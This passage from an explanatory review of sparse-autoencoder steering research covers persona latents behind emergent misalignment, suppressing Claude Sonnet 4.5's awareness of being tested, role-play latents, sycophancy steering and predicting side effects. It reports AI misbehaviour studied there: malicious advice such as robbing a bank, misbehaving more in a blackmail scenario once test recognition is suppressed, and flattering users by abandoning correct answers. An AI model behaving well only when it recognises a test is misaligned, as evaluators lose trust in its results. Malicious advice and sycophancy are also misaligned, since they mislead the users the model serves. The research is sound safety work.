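These results look worse than Anthropic's. In Phi-3 Mini, most outputs began to change only when the clamp went above 10, and by then accuracy had fallen. The early layer, the small autoencoder or the small model could each explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier suspects that a prompt is harmful, which would avoid most of the side effects on ordinary requests.

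### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Training a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the latents responsible. They used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents for the model's middle layer and proceeded as follows:

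1. They ran the model before and after the bad training on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and averaged each latent's activation.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most, averaged over nine badly trained models.
3. They steered the original model with each of these at one fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
4. For each of the 40, they looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

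They then focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects. The strongest fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down made the badly trained models less malicious. Several of the other latents concern sarcasm. The ten latents had different effects. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents increased factual errors.

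Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. An unpleasant character would give bad car advice, so training on bad advice would strengthen that character and bring out its other behaviours. The negative steering experiments support this better than the positive ones, because they changed a behaviour that the badly trained models already showed, and the latent had become more active in those models without steering. But negative steering can subtract more than the latent was contributing, so it is not the same test as ablation.

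Picking the best ten of 1,000 latents also inflates their scores. The negative steering results provide a partial check on this, because the first rounds of selection used only positive steering.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search in four open models and included random latents. They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and found the latents whose activation changed most. They then read these latents' labels and picked 25 to 39 per model that seemed relevant, such as latents for manipulation or mockery. A judge model rated 240 answers to eight open questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both misaligned and coherent. The steering results use each latent's most effective strength among those that made no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

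| Model | Highest after bad training | Highest with one latent | Average of chosen latents | Average of random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 62.1 | Not given | Not given |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 35.0 | 4.63 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7 | 16.3 | 3.28 | 0.20 |

In the two Gemma models, one latent produced more misaligned answers than any of the bad training did. The most striking result, 62.1%, comes from the only model with no figure for random latents. But random latents had so little effect in the other three models that they probably wouldn't account for much of this result.

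The control is demanding because Vetter and colleagues drew 50 random latents per model from the same 200 that had changed most during training. Nearly all of these random latents had no effect on misalignment. So a latent can become much more active in a malicious model without making the model malicious, and how much a latent's activation had changed did not predict how well it steered. The labels helped, but only 25 of the 126 chosen latents produced misaligned answers. The chosen latents also had a small advantage because the researchers tried extra steering strengths for the promising ones.

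Steering could also undo the bad training. Turning up a latent for the assistant's role in Llama reduced misaligned answers after the medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, steering with a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced them from 27.5% to 1.3%. But the latents that best caused misalignment were not always good at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the strongest one did not restore good behaviour across the three kinds of training.

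The random latents were tested only for causing misalignment, not for removing it. This matters because the effects of the bad training may be easy to disrupt. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on correct code removed almost all the misalignment from a GPT-4o model. If so little training is enough, steering with an unrelated latent might be enough too. Both groups limited incoherence but did not report how steering affected knowledge or reasoning, so a model counted as coherent could have lost as much accuracy as Phi-3 Mini did.

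### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Auditors can use latents to test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. If it does, its test results will be misleading, and asking it not to notice the test is unlikely to work. Anthropic tried suppressing this recognition directly before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The news outlet Transformer reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that some of the model's internal representations became active on emails designed to tempt it into blackmail, and that these seemed to represent the scenario as artificial. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

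Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers steered along sparse autoencoder latents that had become more active during the model's later training, including one for "AI safety". That latent makes the result harder to interpret. The model may have misbehaved more because it no longer recognised the test, but suppressing an AI safety latent might also directly reduce its concern for safety, just as the anti-abortion latent changed answers about immigration.

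A control using random latents would show whether any equally strong push increases misbehaviour, but it couldn't separate these two explanations. To separate them, researchers could suppress latents that respond to signs of a test but have nothing to do with safety. They could also suppress the safety latent in situations that don't look like tests. If the model misbehaved more there too, awareness of testing couldn't be the whole explanation.

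Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, found that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, though with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

### The assistant and the characters it plays

Danilov and colleagues, who found latents that make Gemma 3 4B drop out of character, also found two in layer 9 that control how fully it takes on a character. They compared ordinary chats, stories, and role play as a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and steered with each latent at plus and minus twice its peak activation. Turning either latent up made the writing more literary and the characters more vivid, while turning it down made the model sound like an assistant trying to portray a character.

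One of these latents was active at some point in only 4.3% of ordinary chats, but in every story and in at least 97.5% of the role play as three of the four characters. It was active in 45% of the role play as the fourth, a teacher, whose manner was closest to the assistant's. In ordinary chats it was active most often when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%). The assistant sometimes became theatrical in these chats, and turning the latent down restored its usual manner. So the latent was also active when the model behaved, without being steered, in the way that steering produced.

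Danilov and colleagues used random latents as a baseline for one internal measurement. They found the direction in the residual stream that leads from the assistant to the characters, and measured how far steering each of eleven latents moved later layers along it. All eleven made the model more assistant-like when turned down. At the layer where each latent worked best, the gap between steering up and steering down was 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of the random latents' results. A gap of 3.7 is clearly unusual, but many random latents would come close to 1.0.

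For the text itself, they compared steered answers only with unsteered ones. They used a second language model to identify the most coherent change that each latent caused, and it might have found one for random latents too. General damage is unlikely to explain their results, since the two latents had opposite effects when turned up and down. But the second model assessed changes in behaviour, so its verdicts don't show whether such strong steering also made the answers less accurate.

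### Sycophancy

Templeton and colleagues made Claude 3 Sonnet flatter a user by clamping a latent for sycophantic praise. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, changed sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with latents that aren't about praise. They suspected that chat models flatter people partly because the models detect that they are talking to someone. So they looked for latents that respond to signs of this, such as the usual chat format, an instruction to reply to the user, or the word "I" in the user's message.

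For each kind of sign, they found the latent whose activation rose most when the sign was present and the one whose activation rose most when it was absent. They then added each latent's decoder direction to the residual stream. The table shows the results for the strongest kind, where the model either had to reply to someone or just continue a text.

| Measure | Model | Unsteered | With the "reply" latent | With the "continue" latent |
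|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | Gemma | 75.5% | 85.1% | 73.5% |
| | Llama | 72.1% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| Validating users who were in the wrong, compared with human replies | Gemma | +50 points | +81 points | +41 points |
| | Llama | +50 points | +62 points | +25 points |
| Turns before giving way in a debate | Gemma | 3.18 | 2.39 | 3.76 |
| | Llama | 2.77 | 2.17 | 3.46 |

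Across all the latents and measures, 112 of 120 comparisons in the chat models were statistically significant and in the expected direction. In the base models, which have had no training as chatbots, only 4 of 64 were. Sun and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthens the link between recognising an addressee and flattering them. But they steered the Gemma base model at strengths of 2 to 7 and the chat model at strengths of 5 to 70. This could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because two of the chat model's latents worked at a strength of 5.

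The damage to other abilities was small. Sun and colleagues chose strengths that kept MMLU accuracy close to normal, and the largest drop was from 71.5% to 66.6%. The latents that reduced sycophancy barely changed Gemma's scores on two tests of chat quality and slightly raised Llama's scores on one of them. So changing a disposition doesn't have to harm other abilities as much as it did in Phi-3 Mini.

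They also steered with random latents at the same layers and strengths, and write that these had "no such effect", which is true of some measures but not others. Random latents left Gemma's validation score between 47 and 52 points, far below 81. But in one set of Llama debates, they made the model give way after 2.22 turns on average instead of 3.35. The latent chosen for that setting reduced the figure only from 2.77 to 2.63.

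Steering with random latents may also produce some of the apparent reductions in sycophancy. On a measure of how readily Llama accepts a misleading account of a dispute, the model scored 0.36 without steering, 0.24 to 0.28 with random latents, and 0.22 to 0.30 with the latents meant to reduce sycophancy. However, the random latents were tested on only 100 examples, while the unsteered score appears to come from the full set. Running the unsteered model on the same 100 examples would show whether the random latents lowered the score.

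Sun and colleagues also ablated a "reply" latent in the Llama chat model, which reduced the activation of a later sycophancy latent by at least 98%. A similar ablation in Gemma reduced the activation by 74% on moral questions but increased it by 11% on exam questions. These results link the two latents, at least in Llama, but they measure an internal activation rather than how sycophantic the answers were.

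### Predicting side effects before steering

Researchers usually discover side effects by steering a model and checking what else changed, which is slow with thousands of latents. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict side effects from properties of the latents. Duan tested 300 latents in each of four models by adding each latent's decoder direction once, at the last token of a passage.

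One is stability, or how similar the effect on the output is from one passage to the next. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of logit changes in passage $i$, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average over $n$ passages, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|$$

A score of 1 means the changes always lie along the same line. The other measure is collateral, the number of latents in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Collateral per unit of effect is this number divided by the length of the logit changes. For example, a latent that disturbs 20 later latents and produces logit changes of length 10 has a collateral of 2 per unit of effect.

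Duan's predictions used four kinds of information:

- how the latent's encoder and decoder vectors are arranged, including how close the decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours
- how often the latent fires
- which other latents fire with it
- how strongly its decoder direction affects the logits directly

A latent whose direction is close to many others is likely to affect whatever later layers do with those other directions, so it should have more side effects.

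Duan then used a simple regression to predict how the latents would rank. In the table, a correlation of 0 means the predicted order was unrelated to the actual order, and 1 means the two matched exactly. The stability column uses a version of $S$ that also penalises effects that reverse direction. For the last column, Duan used new passages to compare the unused latents predicted to be cleanest with those predicted to be messiest.

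| Model | Correlation for stability | Correlation for collateral | Advantage of the latents predicted to be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | More stable, less collateral per effect |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | More stable |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Slightly less collateral per effect |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Less collateral per effect |

The correlations for collateral partly reflect the size of the push. A latent that changes the output more will usually also disturb more later latents, and some latents have longer decoder directions. The last column is more informative because it adjusts for this by giving collateral per unit of effect. In Llama, this was 0.209 for the clean group, about a quarter lower than the 0.281 for the messy group.

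Duan also included randomly chosen latents, which let us check whether the predictions are better than picking at random. In GPT-2, the clean group scored 0.610 for stability, the messy group 0.538 and the random group about 0.578. Choosing clean latents instead of random ones therefore raises stability by about 0.032, less than half of the 0.072 difference between clean and messy latents.

The method worked to some extent in every model, but the best predictor varied by model. Crowded decoder directions mattered most in GPT-2, direct effects on the logits best predicted side effects in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder vector was the best single predictor in Gemma. Within Llama, switching to an autoencoder with four times as many latents also changed which side effects the selection reduced. Researchers would therefore have to steer with a sample of latents from each new autoencoder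 before they could predict the side effects of the rest.

These predictions may also not apply to steering strong enough to change a disposition. Duan added each decoder direction with a multiplier of 1 at a single token, while Sun and colleagues used multipliers of up to 70 at every token. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral weakened at a multiplier of just 2. Counting disturbed latents also doesn't measure lost knowledge or increased bias. Duan's method would be more useful to developers if it could predict, for instance, that steering with the refusal latent would halve Phi-3 Mini's maths score, but that would require training the predictions on benchmark results.
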